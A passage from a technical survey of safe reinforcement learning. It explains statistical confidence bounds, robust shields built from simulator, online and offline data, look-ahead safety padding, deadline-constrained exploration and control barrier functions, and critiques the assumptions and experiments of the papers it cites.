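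Even a good shortcut will usually fail this test. If the true risk is 0.5%, half the 1% the designer wants to certify, the drone crashes at least once in 368 flights with probability 1 − 0.995^368, or 84%. With one crash, the designer needs 555 flights in total to get the bound below 1%. For a 90% chance of certifying the shortcut, the designer should plan roughly 3,200 flights, about 16 of which will end in a crash. The bound is valid only if the designer fixes the number of flights in advance. If the designer could start again after each crash, even a shortcut with a 2% risk would eventually produce 368 flights in a row without one.

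A model has many transitions, and the interval for any of them could miss the true probability. If each interval misses with probability at most τ and there are ψ transitions, all the intervals are right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence in a model with 10,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.0005%. The number of clean flights needed rises only from 368 to 1,284, because it depends on the logarithm of τ. It grows faster with precision, since certifying half the risk takes twice as many clean flights.

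The choice of interval matters even more. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the same margin around every estimate:

margin = √(ln(2/τ) / 2*n*).

Estimating a single transition probability to within 1% at 95% confidence takes 18,445 trials by Hoeffding's formula, about 50 times the number of clean flights above. The formula doesn't take into account that counts of rare events vary less. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, call the statistical methods in earlier algorithms of this kind "quite naive". Better statistics would make every method in the rest of this section less restrictive with the same data.

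### The worst case inside the intervals

A robust shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. It replaces the recursion for the smallest achievable risk with

β(*x*) = min over actions *a* of max over *P* in the intervals of Σ *P*(*x′*) β(*x′*).

The worst case can't put every next state at its upper bound, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The program instead starts with all the lower bounds and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first. For example, suppose an action can end in a crash, near a wall or in open air:

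| Next state | Smallest achievable risk there | Interval | Best case | Point estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 100% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Near a wall | 10% | 20–40% | 20% | 30% | 39% |
| Open air | 1% | 60–80% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Risk of the action | | | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

If the threshold is 5%, a robust shield blocks this action because it assumes the worst case. A shield that uses the point estimates allows it, and so does an optimistic shield, which assumes the best case. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true risk can't exceed the worst-case risk, so a designer can be as confident in the robust shield as in the intervals.

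### Transitions that nobody has seen

The upper bound on the crash probability never reaches zero, however many flights the drone completes without crashing. After a million such flights, it is still about 0.0004%. If the drone keeps flying indefinitely, even this small a risk per flight makes an eventual crash certain, so the worst-case total risk is 100% regardless of the data. The graph solves this problem where it rules out the transition to a crash. Without a graph, the model has to include the possibility that any action leads to any state, including the error states.

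*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) confirms that analysing a property that has no time limit requires some prior knowledge of the system. The paper considers two kinds of knowledge. One is a minimum transition probability. The other adds the number of possible next states for each action, so that once the program has seen that many different ones, none is missing. A previous algorithm that relied on the minimum probability would have run for longer than the age of the universe on a system with 12 states. Ashok and colleagues instead counted transitions and built a model from the counts, which often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

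A minimum probability helps because it rules out transitions too rare to notice. In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 minus the minimum probability, too little probability remains for another next state. Suppose the minimum is 1% and all 368 flights ended in the same cell. The lower bound for that cell is then just over 99%, so the program can delete the crash from the model.

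This test needs far more data when an action has several outcomes. If the drone ends up in two cells equally often, the two lower bounds add up to more than 99% only after more than 38,000 flights. A direct calculation for a single transition needs fewer flights. If the probability of a crash is at least 1%, the chance of seeing no crash in 299 flights is less than 5%.

Ashok and colleagues call a minimum probability a relatively light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, where the rates usually have known bounds. The assumption is more demanding for rare failures. To cover a motor that fails once in a million steps, the minimum can be no higher than one in a million, and ruling out such a failure takes about 3.7 million steps without one. If the designer assumes a minimum of 1% and a crash really has a probability of 0.01%, the drone has a 96% chance of completing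 368 flights without crashing, after which the program wrongly rules out a crash.

### Robust shields from simulator samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine interval models with the violation budget, using each action's worst-case risk. They prove that the budget's guarantee then holds for all probabilities in the intervals, even if these change from step to step. The guarantee therefore holds in the real environment if the intervals contain the true probabilities. As before, the risk at the starting state must be no higher than the threshold, but here it is the worst-case risk.

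Two more theorems concern reward. The shield permits policies that earn nearly as much as the best policy that is safe throughout the interval model. As the intervals narrow, this reward approaches that of the best safe policy in the real environment. The theorems require a policy that stays strictly below the threshold in the worst case, and a safety model whose history determines the full history, including whatever the model leaves out. One test environment fails the second requirement because it has a data buffer that fills and empties at random and affects only the reward, so only the safety theorem applies there.

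The experiments compared four shields in six environments:

| What the shield uses | Did the agent meet the threshold? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Yes | The reference for the others |
| Point estimates | Often not, with small and moderate samples | Often high |
| Intervals and the graph | Yes, where the data sufficed to build a shield | Low with few samples, near the reference with many |
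| Intervals and a minimum probability | Yes, where the data sufficed to build a shield | Low with few samples, near the reference with many |

Point estimates fail because small samples can miss real risks. If an action has a 5% risk of failure, ten samples will include no failures about 60% of the time. The estimated risk is then zero, and the agent may take the action without limit. The robust shields can overestimate risk instead. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

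In four of the six environments, the threshold allowed a violation in half of all episodes. It was 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 1% in a grid world where an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps. Each result averages three random seeds. These results are enough to show that point estimates can fail badly, but they are weak evidence about whether a robust shield keeps violations to 1% of episodes.

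The shield can protect the agent only after it has been built. To build it, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, including the actions that lead straight to a violation. They could do this because their simulator could be started in any state. Their safety model of Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples for each of four moves would come to about 370 million in total. A real drone that collected data this way would crash repeatedly before it had a shield.

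The 95% confidence also refers to the simulator's probabilities. If the simulated wind is weaker than the real wind, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. It is also an assumption that the simulator is isolated from the real world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes tests, not training runs, in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the real internet although their instructions said they had no access.

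### Collecting the data under the shield

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues train an agent that knows the MDP's graph but not its transition probabilities. Every episode begins in the same initial state, so the method does not need a simulator that can start in arbitrary states. The agent learns with Q-learning while a program counts the transitions it experiences. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

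By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the least risky action and any others within one percentage point of it, however high their risk.

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- The first is a point estimate that starts from the assumption that all possible next states are equally likely. With their settings and two possible outcomes, the estimated risk of a crash is 50% before the first flight and still 2.3% after 368 clean ones. A point estimate can thus be more cautious than a confidence bound.
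- The second uses Hoeffding intervals, the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee from finite data.
- The third, their default, updates the bounds with a simple weighted average of the old bound and the new counts. Its intervals narrow quickly, but they can be much too narrow. If a transition has a probability of 50% and its interval starts at almost 0 to 1, then 1,000 observations shrink the interval to one percentage point, and it misses the true value nearly three times out of four.

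The experiments ran each configuration 100 times in five small environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. In most environments, an agent whose shield estimated the transition probabilities violated the specification during training about as often as one whose shield knew them exactly. Agents without a shield were generally less safe. The difference was largest in an environment where the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, and in another where it collects rewards near a gravity well.

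The final policies show the same pattern. Brorholt and colleagues calculated each policy's risk from the true model, so these figures don't depend on a small number of test episodes. With the default settings, the shielded agent violated the specification in 0% of episodes on the roads and 3.9% near the gravity well, compared with 40.1% and 99.2% without a shield. However, it earned much less reward than the unshielded agent in both environments.

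The default agent did worst in a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, where its final policy violated the specification in 8.3% of episodes. The violation rate could exceed the 5% threshold because the shield mostly used its fallback. The other plane moves at random, so the program needs more data to predict it than to learn about fixed obstacles.

None of these agents had a guarantee during learning. In the first 1,000 episodes the shield has no data, so nearly every action looks unsafe in the worst case and the fallback chooses the action. The default intervals never carry a statistical guarantee. At each step, the agent also has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield and picking any action at random, so it does this at least once in more than 99% of 100-step episodes.

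### When caution blocks the data

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield because a strict shield can block the actions that would provide the data needed to improve it. Suppose a drone can take two routes and the threshold for crash risk is 5%. It has flown the first route 1,000 times with 20 crashes, which puts the upper bound on its risk at about 3%. It has never flown the second, so the upper bound there is 100% and a robust shield blocks the route, even though its true risk is 0.1%. Only flights along the second route could lower that bound, and the shield prevents them. The drone therefore keeps flying the first route and crashing in 2% of its flights.

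Similarly, in the aircraft simulation, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data there, which made the route look safer than states the agent had hardly visited. The shield then kept the agent on that route. An optimistic shield sometimes led to a safer final policy.

When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. This made no difference in some environments, because the first acceptable route was good enough, but in two the agent missed better routes.

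An optimistic shield avoids the trap by allowing untried actions until the data show they are unsafe, but the agent then has to discover dangers by experience. Suppose an action causes a crash one time in five, and the shield blocks an action when the 95% lower bound on its crash probability exceeds 5%. After three crashes in 15 flights, the bound is 4.3%, so the shield still allows the action. A fourth crash on the 20th flight raises the bound to 5.7%, and the shield blocks it.

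Updating the shield more often doesn't reliably reduce violations. In the aircraft simulation, the final policy violated the specification in 12.9% of episodes with shield updates every 250 episodes and in 7.0% with updates every 2,000. Near the gravity well, the rates were 0% and 8.2%, respectively. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. This would give the agent more data but move the violations to the beginning of training, when a guarantee is hardest to get.

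### Shields from existing records

Sometimes the data already exist because people or an older controller have been doing the job for years. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such records in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and acts in the environment only once its policy is finished, so it can't cause violations while it learns. The policy that produced the records may have caused many, however.

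Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows the graph and which states are unsafe. They build Hoeffding intervals that hold for the whole model with 90% confidence. Their shield allows an action only if, in the worst case, the agent can still have a probability above 1 minus the threshold of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. They prove that, with at least 90% confidence, every action the shield allows also meets the threshold in the real environment.

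The proof assumes that every state has such an action. This assumption often fails when there is little data, and the shield then uses the same kind of fallback as in Brorholt and colleagues' work. The shield also does not count risks the agent has already taken, so the total risk of a series of permitted actions can exceed the threshold, as with the drone's 100 shortcuts.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with algorithms that improve on the recorded policy. One of these changes the policy only for actions that occur often enough in the data and otherwise keeps the old behaviour, including any that is dangerous. The shield removes the unsafe actions from the old policy as well and spreads their probability evenly over the safe ones.

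The experiments compared shielded and unshielded policies in four environments, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded policies earned more reward on average, and the improvement was usually larger in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, neither kind of policy reached the goal when the dataset was small, but the shielded policies stayed out of the holes while the unshielded ones risked falling in.

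Galesloot and colleagues judged safety indirectly, by reward. In their tests, only unsafe states carry negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes enter one. A policy with a positive average may also enter unsafe states if it reaches the goal often enough to offset the penalties.

In some environments, the old policy with the shield applied earned less as the dataset grew. With little data, wide intervals had kept the agent well below the fixed threshold, which was 20% in three of the four environments. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed more risky actions. A designer who picks a lenient threshold so that a shield exists when data is scarce may therefore have to lower it later.

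The contents of the records depend on who produced them. In a test with a boat near a waterfall, the recorded policy was 95% random, so it tried everything and often went over the edge. A careful human pilot would leave records of a few good routes and almost nothing about the rest. The shield would block most of the actions the pilot never took, including the safe ones, and an agent that learns only from the records can't find out which of them are safe.

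## Using partial knowledge of the agent's own moves

The agent in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) starts with a rough belief about where its actions take it, sees only its immediate surroundings, and has no map. It learns in a similar way to the trainee helicopter pilot described in the paper, who knows roughly what the controls do and can see the ground but has no model of the whole environment. The pilot lifts off slightly, lands at once, and tries longer hops as the controls become familiar.

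### Estimating the risk of the next few moves

The agent sees the labels of all states within a fixed number of steps, which was two in the main experiment. Before each action, it estimates the risk as follows:

1. It marks a visible state as unsafe if reading that state's labels would make the formula impossible to satisfy.
2. It gives visible safe states the value 1 and all others 0, including those it can't see.
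3. It works backwards for *H* steps, replacing the value *u*(*x*) of each visible safe state with min over actions *a* of Σ P(*x*, *a*, *x′*) *u*(*x′*), where P is its current belief about its own moves.
4. It calculates the risk of each action *a* in its present state *s* as 1 − Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *u*(*s′*), and blocks the action if the risk reaches a critical threshold.

Because the third step takes a minimum, the agent assumes that its later actions will be the worst possible. Jansen and colleagues build their shields on the opposite assumption, that later actions will be the best possible.

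Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, and *H* is one. An agent two cells from a cliff considers stepping to the edge cell. That step can't take it over the cliff, but its risk is calculated as 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the probability of reaching the edge and then stepping over it. From the edge cell, moving along the cliff has a risk of 90% and stepping back has a risk of 9%. The threshold therefore must be much higher than any acceptable crash probability, and Hasanbeig and colleagues set it at 82%.

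The calculation is less cautious about rules that depend on the order of events, because it checks all visible labels against the automaton's current state. Suppose a robot must not enter a clean room after driving through paint. While its wheels are clean, the robot counts both places as safe, even if they are next to each other. Once it has driven into the paint, it recalculates and marks the clean room as unsafe. This is soon enough to avoid breaking the rule unless the only way out of the paint leads through the clean room.

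### How the safe padding changes

Hasanbeig and colleagues call the set of states and actions that the agent currently considers safe to explore its "safe padding". On the first visit to a state, the agent may take only the least risky action. With more visits, it may choose among more of the actions below the threshold. The look-ahead *H* also shrinks as the agent revisits a state, from the full viewing distance to one step.

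The agent updates its belief about an action by counting where the action has taken it. If the agent slips towards a danger, the estimated risk can rise above the threshold, which shrinks the padding. But shortening the look-ahead makes the padding grow without any evidence that a danger has gone. An agent may visit a cell a hundred times and still know little about what lies three steps beyond it.

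The agent can also draw wrong conclusions from the counts, because it keeps separate counts for each pair of state and action. On a grid of 400 cells with five actions, it makes 2,000 estimates of what may be the same tendency to slip, and each may rest on too few moves to detect that tendency.

### Violations during training

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. The agent moved as intended 85% of the time and otherwise ended up in a random neighbouring cell or stayed put, but it initially believed its moves always succeeded. The second test was a Pac-Man game with more than 80,000 states, in which each ghost chased Pac-Man 90% of the time and otherwise moved at random.

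| Environment | Training episodes | Violations without padding | Violations with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48%, or about 182 | None |
| Pac-Man | 20,000 | 52.69%, or about 10,500 | 10.77%, or about 2,150 |

On the grid, learning also converged after 170 episodes with the padding and 500 without it. The wrong initial belief did no visible harm, perhaps because the risk calculation makes an overconfident agent more cautious. An agent that expects every move to succeed also expects a deliberate step over the edge to succeed, so it stays further from the edge at first.

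The grid result is weaker evidence for unknown environments, because Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately chose a threshold close to the moves' true success rate and a viewing distance close to the width of the bridge gap. They advise more conservative settings for such environments. The Pac-Man figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, the unprotected agent needed 80,000 episodes for its first win, but in the table it succeeded in 47% of 20,000 episodes.

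Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably, and the resulting policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. No theorem limits the number of violations before convergence, so safety during training depends on the local model being accurate enough.

The convergence condition also conflicts with safety, as it did for the agents that Cohen and colleagues studied. Blocking a risky action prevents violations but breaks the condition. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would not use the blocked actions. They acknowledge, however, that the threshold can change the final policy when the safest route is not the best one.

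### Adding a margin for uncertainty

An estimate based on two moves deserves less trust than the same estimate based on two hundred. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the agent a probability distribution over its possible transition probabilities. From this distribution, the agent calculates the mean *m* and variance *V* of each action's risk, and allows the action only if

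*m* + √(*V* × *C* / (1 − *C*))

is within a chosen limit. *C* is the required confidence. If the mean is 1%, the standard deviation is 1% and *C* is 90%, the agent treats the risk as 4%. *C* falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, which removes the margin. If no action meets the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest mean risk. Unlike the 2020 method, this one assumes that the agent will act as safely as it can afterwards.

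The formula comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution, but Mitta and colleagues only approximate the mean and variance, so the confidence is approximate too. They prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state and action infinitely often, but this again gives no bound for the first episode.

They tested the method on another slippery bridge, with moves that succeeded 96% of the time. The results below are averages over ten agents with five actions each:

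| Initial belief about moves | Risk limit | Episodes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 33% | 500 | 54.2 |
| No information | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 |
| Moves succeed 75% of the time, held weakly | 33% | 500 | 32.1 |
| Moves succeed 75% of the time, held weakly | 1% | 500 | 0.5 |
| Moves succeed 96% of the time, held strongly | 1% | 500 | 14.4 |
| Moves succeed 96% of the time, held strongly | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 |
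| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 990.5 |

With a 1% limit, the agent with the accurate belief had far more violations than the one that underestimated its control. The first agent correctly put the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring cell at 1%, so it would walk beside unsafe cells, and the small risks added up. The other agent put that chance at 6.25% and kept one cell further away.

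Agents with no information had violations in 28% of episodes under the stricter limit, compared with 11% under the looser one. Near the bridge, every action seemed too risky, so the agent chose the one with the lowest estimated risk, which initially meant choosing at random. If it stayed put and nothing went wrong, staying looked like the safest action, so it kept staying beside the danger until it slipped.

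### Dangers beyond the look-ahead

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates a dead end with a robot that looks two steps ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but can't tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat further away. Once it is on the belt, no action can keep it out of the second vat. The cautious agent of 2020 has the same weakness, which gets worse as its look-ahead shortens.

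If dangers stay in place and the agent moves one cell at a time, a viewing distance of two is enough for the agent to see an unsafe cell before entering it. That distance is not enough if a danger can cross the visible area in one step or a slip can carry the agent beyond that area. In Pac-Man, ghosts can still surround the agent, as they did even when Jansen and colleagues used a longer look-ahead.

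Looking further ahead requires a wider view and a model that stays accurate over more steps. Mitta and colleagues compared look-aheads of two and three steps in a small Pac-Man maze, training one agent with each. The two-step agent had 77 violations in 311 episodes, and the three-step agent had 68 in 275. These rates are almost the same because training stopped once the overall success rate exceeded 75%. The experiment therefore shows only that the three-step agent passed that threshold 36 episodes sooner, which could be due to chance.

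### Meeting a deadline in every episode

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) assumes that the agent has a map of the whole environment but only rough information about how reliable its moves are. In every episode, a drone has to pick up and deliver a package within a fixed time while it learns where else it can earn rewards. The time limit makes this a safety specification. For robots with continuous motion, researchers can use signal temporal logic, as in several papers cited in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*.

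The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The agent knows the labels of all states and the possible next states for each action.
- It also knows which next states have a probability of at least 1 − ε, for a given ε. It doesn't need the exact probabilities.
- From every state, some route made up of these likely moves completes the task.
- An unlikely move can increase the distance to completion by at most one step.
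- At the start of every episode, a worst-case calculation gives at least the required probability of finishing in time.

A simplified example shows how the agent uses this knowledge. Suppose it is three cells from its destination, and each move towards it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. If it heads straight there, its chance of arriving in time depends on the number of steps left:

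| Steps left | Failed moves it can afford | Probability of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.729 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.948 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.948 + 6 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.991 |

If the required probability is 95%, the agent must stop exploring when five steps remain, because wasting one step would reduce its chance to 94.8%. With six steps left, it can still explore if it is sure to stay within three cells. It can't risk ending up four cells away, because its chance from there with five steps left is only 91.9%.

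Before learning starts, the algorithm makes this comparison for every combination of state, task progress and remaining time. It removes an action if any possible next state would leave the agent with too low a probability of completing the task in time. The agent explores among the remaining actions. If there are none, it takes the shortest route of likely moves to complete the task.

Aksaray and colleagues allow a failed move to take the agent one step backwards, which costs two steps in total. With *k* steps left and a distance of *d*, the agent can therefore afford (*k* − *d*)/2 failures, rounded down. Their lower bound is the sum of

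*k*! / (*i*! (*k* − *i*)!) × ε^*i* × (1 − ε)^(*k* − *i*)

over every number of failures *i* from zero to that limit. For *d* = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 91.9% with five steps left and first exceeds 95% with seven, when it is 97.4%.

In the main simulation, a drone on an 8 × 8 grid had 62 steps for each delivery and return trip. The required probability of completing the task was 70%, and the drone completed it in 341,060 of 400,000 episodes, or 85.3%. Over the same number of episodes, an ordinary Q-learning agent rewarded only for completing the task did so 35.8% of the time. The drone's overall success rate doesn't directly test the guarantee for the first episode, because each training run has only one first episode.

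### When the agent gets ahead of schedule

The 2021 algorithm lets the agent return to exploring whenever a successful move gives it time to spare. This leaves a gap in the proof, which the simplified example can illustrate with a requirement of 97%. Starting three cells away with five steps left, the agent has to head for its destination. If the first move succeeds, it is two cells away with four steps left and may waste a step, because its chance would still be 97.2%. If the first move fails, its chance is 94.8%. Overall, it arrives in time with probability

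0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.948 = 0.9696,

which is slightly below 97%. The agent has spent the advantage from its good luck, which was needed to balance the bad luck. The paper's lower bound is usually more cautious than the exact probability, which may hide the problem in practice, but the proof doesn't account for this effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023) require that once the agent stops exploring, it pursues the task until it succeeds or fails. Every permitted exploratory action leads to a state with at least the required chance of success, and the agent can't waste that chance later. Their theorem therefore gives a valid guarantee for each episode. To allow more exploration, they also divide the task into stages with separate requirements. With four stages and an overall requirement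 of 90%, each stage needs a success probability of about 97.4%, the fourth root of 0.9.

The 2023 method also covers more specifications. The earlier guarantee lets individual deadlines shift as long as the whole mission finishes on time, and it doesn't cover requirements such as "always stay in this region". Lin and colleagues keep the original deadlines and allow such requirements. They replace ε with an interval model and work backwards from the deadline, assuming the worst case within the model's bounds.

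### Where the deadline guarantee fails

The agent's view is unlimited only because the designer has supplied the map, and the calculation omits any obstacle missing from that map. The 2021 theorem requires a route to completion from every state, which rules out dead ends, so it doesn't apply to a drone that can be destroyed during its mission. The 2023 method allows for dead ends by giving them a success probability of zero, provided that the transition bounds include every move that can lead to one.

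The guarantee weakens if moves are less reliable than assumed. In the example with five steps left, the probability of arriving in time falls from 99.1% to 94.2% if moves succeed 80% of the time, and to 83.7% if they succeed 70%. Aksaray and colleagues tested only the safe case, in which the real failure rate was 10% and the agent assumed 10%, 15% or 20%. With a 70% requirement, raising the assumed rate from 10% to 20% increased task completion from 83.9% to 99.0% but reduced the average reward late in training from 193.9 to 130.6.

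An accurate average success rate isn't enough if failures occur together. Suppose that in one episode out of ten, the wind stops the drone from making any progress. Each move succeeds 90% of the time on average, but the drone can meet the deadline in at most 90% of episodes, however early it stops exploring. The model would have to include the wind in the state.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) relies less on a cautious guess by measuring how often a fixed policy completes the task. At first, the agent uses this policy in every episode. Once the lower confidence bound on the policy's success rate exceeds the required rate, the agent can devote some episodes entirely to reward. If the required rate is 70% and the lower bound is 95%, the agent needs the policy in only 0.70/0.95,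 or about 74%, of episodes.

This keeps the completion rate closer to the requirement, and in the simulations it made rewards largely independent of ε. The agent still needs prior knowledge to show that the task policy is good enough in the first episode, and later episodes depend on the confidence bound being correct. In the other 26% of episodes, the agent doesn't have to try to complete the task. That may be acceptable if failure means a package arrives late, but not if the specification is a rule against hitting people.

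## Continuous systems with a known safe set and bounded model error

A program can work backwards through the finitely many states of a drone on a grid, but not through those of a real drone, whose position and speed can take any value. A real drone also almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a program can't count how often an action there led to a crash. Dividing the values into small ranges, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the water level, works for one or two quantities. But three position coordinates and three speeds, with 100 ranges each, give 100⁶ states, or a trillion.

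Designers of continuous systems usually start with a nominal model, which is a set of physical equations that roughly describes how the system moves, and a bound on how far the real system can deviate from it. They also need a safe set, a set of states in which the agent can remain forever without violating the specification. It serves the same purpose as the winning region of a finite model. The agent has to start in this set because it has no data before its first action.

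### Stopping distances

Suppose a car drives towards a wall and must never hit it. At speed *v* and with constant deceleration *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The brakes can actually deliver 8 m/s², but the designer doesn't know this at first:

| Braking the designer can rely on | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 50 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 m/s² | 50 m | 20 m/s |
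| At least 6 m/s² | 33 m | 24.5 m/s |
| At least 8 m/s² | 25 m | 28.3 m/s |

The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car can still stop with the braking in the first column. It grows from row to row because the designer's uncertainty shrinks, not because the car changes. The car can collect the necessary data without leaving the first, smallest set. For example, it can brake hard 100 m from the wall, where even the weakest braking would stop it in time.

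If the lower bound is wrong, the safe set is wrong too. On an icy road that allows only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 50 m from the wall hits it at 10 m/s.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* measures how far a state is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For the car, a natural choice is the spare distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the wall. The agent may take an action only if

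rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. If α is 1 per second, a car with 20 m to spare may use up its spare distance at 20 m/s, but a car with 1 m to spare may use it up at only 1 m/s. At the edge, the spare distance may not shrink at all. After *t* seconds, at least e^(−α*t*) of the initial spare distance is left, so it never falls below zero.

To check an action *a*, a program needs a model of how the state *s* changes. The usual form is

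rate of change of *s* = *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a* + *e*(*s*).

Here *f* and *g* are the nominal model, with *f* giving the motion without any action and *g* the effect of the action. The last term, *e*, is the model's unknown error. The condition on the action then becomes

∇*h*(*s*) · (*f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a* + *e*(*s*)) ≥ −α*h*(*s*),

where ∇*h* lists how quickly *h* changes with each component of the state. Since nobody knows *e*(*s*), the program has to make sure that the inequality holds for every error within the bound. A looser bound therefore leaves fewer permitted actions.

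For the car, the condition limits the acceleration to at most *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, a car with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² can stop with 10 m to spare, and it must already slow down at 2 m/s² or more. If the data establish that it can brake at 6 m/s², it can stop with almost 27 m to spare and may speed up at up to 2 m/s².

As in post-shielding, a program replaces any action that violates the condition. Here it picks the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The guarantee assumes that the program corrects the action continuously. If it does so ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between corrections, so the designer has to add a safety margin.

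### Error bounds from a Gaussian process

In many systems the error bound comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports its own uncertainty. It predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and larger further away. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use one to learn the error *e*(*s*) while the robot is training. Their bound has the form

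|true error − predicted error| ≤ *k* × standard deviation.

If *k* is 4 and the model predicts braking of 7 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.75, the car can rely on 4 m/s². Once further tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.25, it can rely on 6 m/s².

The measurements alone can't justify any value of *k*, since an unknown function could do anything between two of them. The designer therefore has to assume that the function is smooth. A component of the Gaussian process called the kernel specifies how similar the function's values should be at any two states. The function's norm, a single number computed with respect to this kernel, measures how complicated the function is. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, assume that the designer knows an upper limit *B* on this norm. They then use

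*k* = *B* + √(ln det(*I* + *K*/σ²) + 2 ln(*n*/δ)),

where *K* contains the kernel's values for all pairs of measurements, σ describes the noise, *n* is the number of state components and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds are wrong. The determinant term starts at zero and grows as data come in. For a drone with six state components and a δ of 1%, *k* is at least *B* + 3.6.

With probability at least 1 − δ, these bounds hold for every state and after every model update. With δ = 0.01, the chance that any bound fails at any point in training is therefore at most 1%.

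All of this depends on *B*. Cai and Vasile assume only that the norm is finite and leave *k* for the designer to choose, but the designer can't know which *k* is large enough without knowing how large the norm could be. Setting *B* too low makes the intervals too narrow, so the car may overestimate its braking, while setting it too high keeps the car safe but slows learning. A smooth model can miss an abrupt change, such as a patch of ice between two dry test sites.

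### Joining barriers to temporal-logic tasks

A barrier keeps the agent in a fixed set of states, whereas a temporal-logic formula can forbid different things at different times. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) selects barriers according to the current state of the formula's automaton. In one example, a robot has to visit region C before it may enter region A or B. While the automaton is in its starting state, entering A or B would send it to its error state. A program turns this transition into two barriers that keep the robot's distance from the centres of A and B above their radius. When the robot reaches C, the automaton leaves its starting state and both barriers stop applying.

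The designer knows the automaton's transition table, so the robot only has to learn how it moves. But a barrier protects an agent only if it is already inside the safe set, and a change in the automaton's state can introduce a new safe set. Suppose a car must not pass a traffic light once it is red. If the light turns red when the car is 40 m away at 20 m/s and can rely on only 4 m/s² of braking, the car is outside the new safe set because it may need 50 m to stop. The designer has to anticipate the change, for example with a yellow phase, just as the water-tank shield accounts for the steps during which the valve must keep its setting after a switch.

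Li and Belta tested their method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two goals and then a third, without leaving a channel on the way. They knew the equations for the robot's motion. With the barriers on, the robot stayed in the channel throughout training. Without them, it left the channel at first and gradually learned to stay inside.

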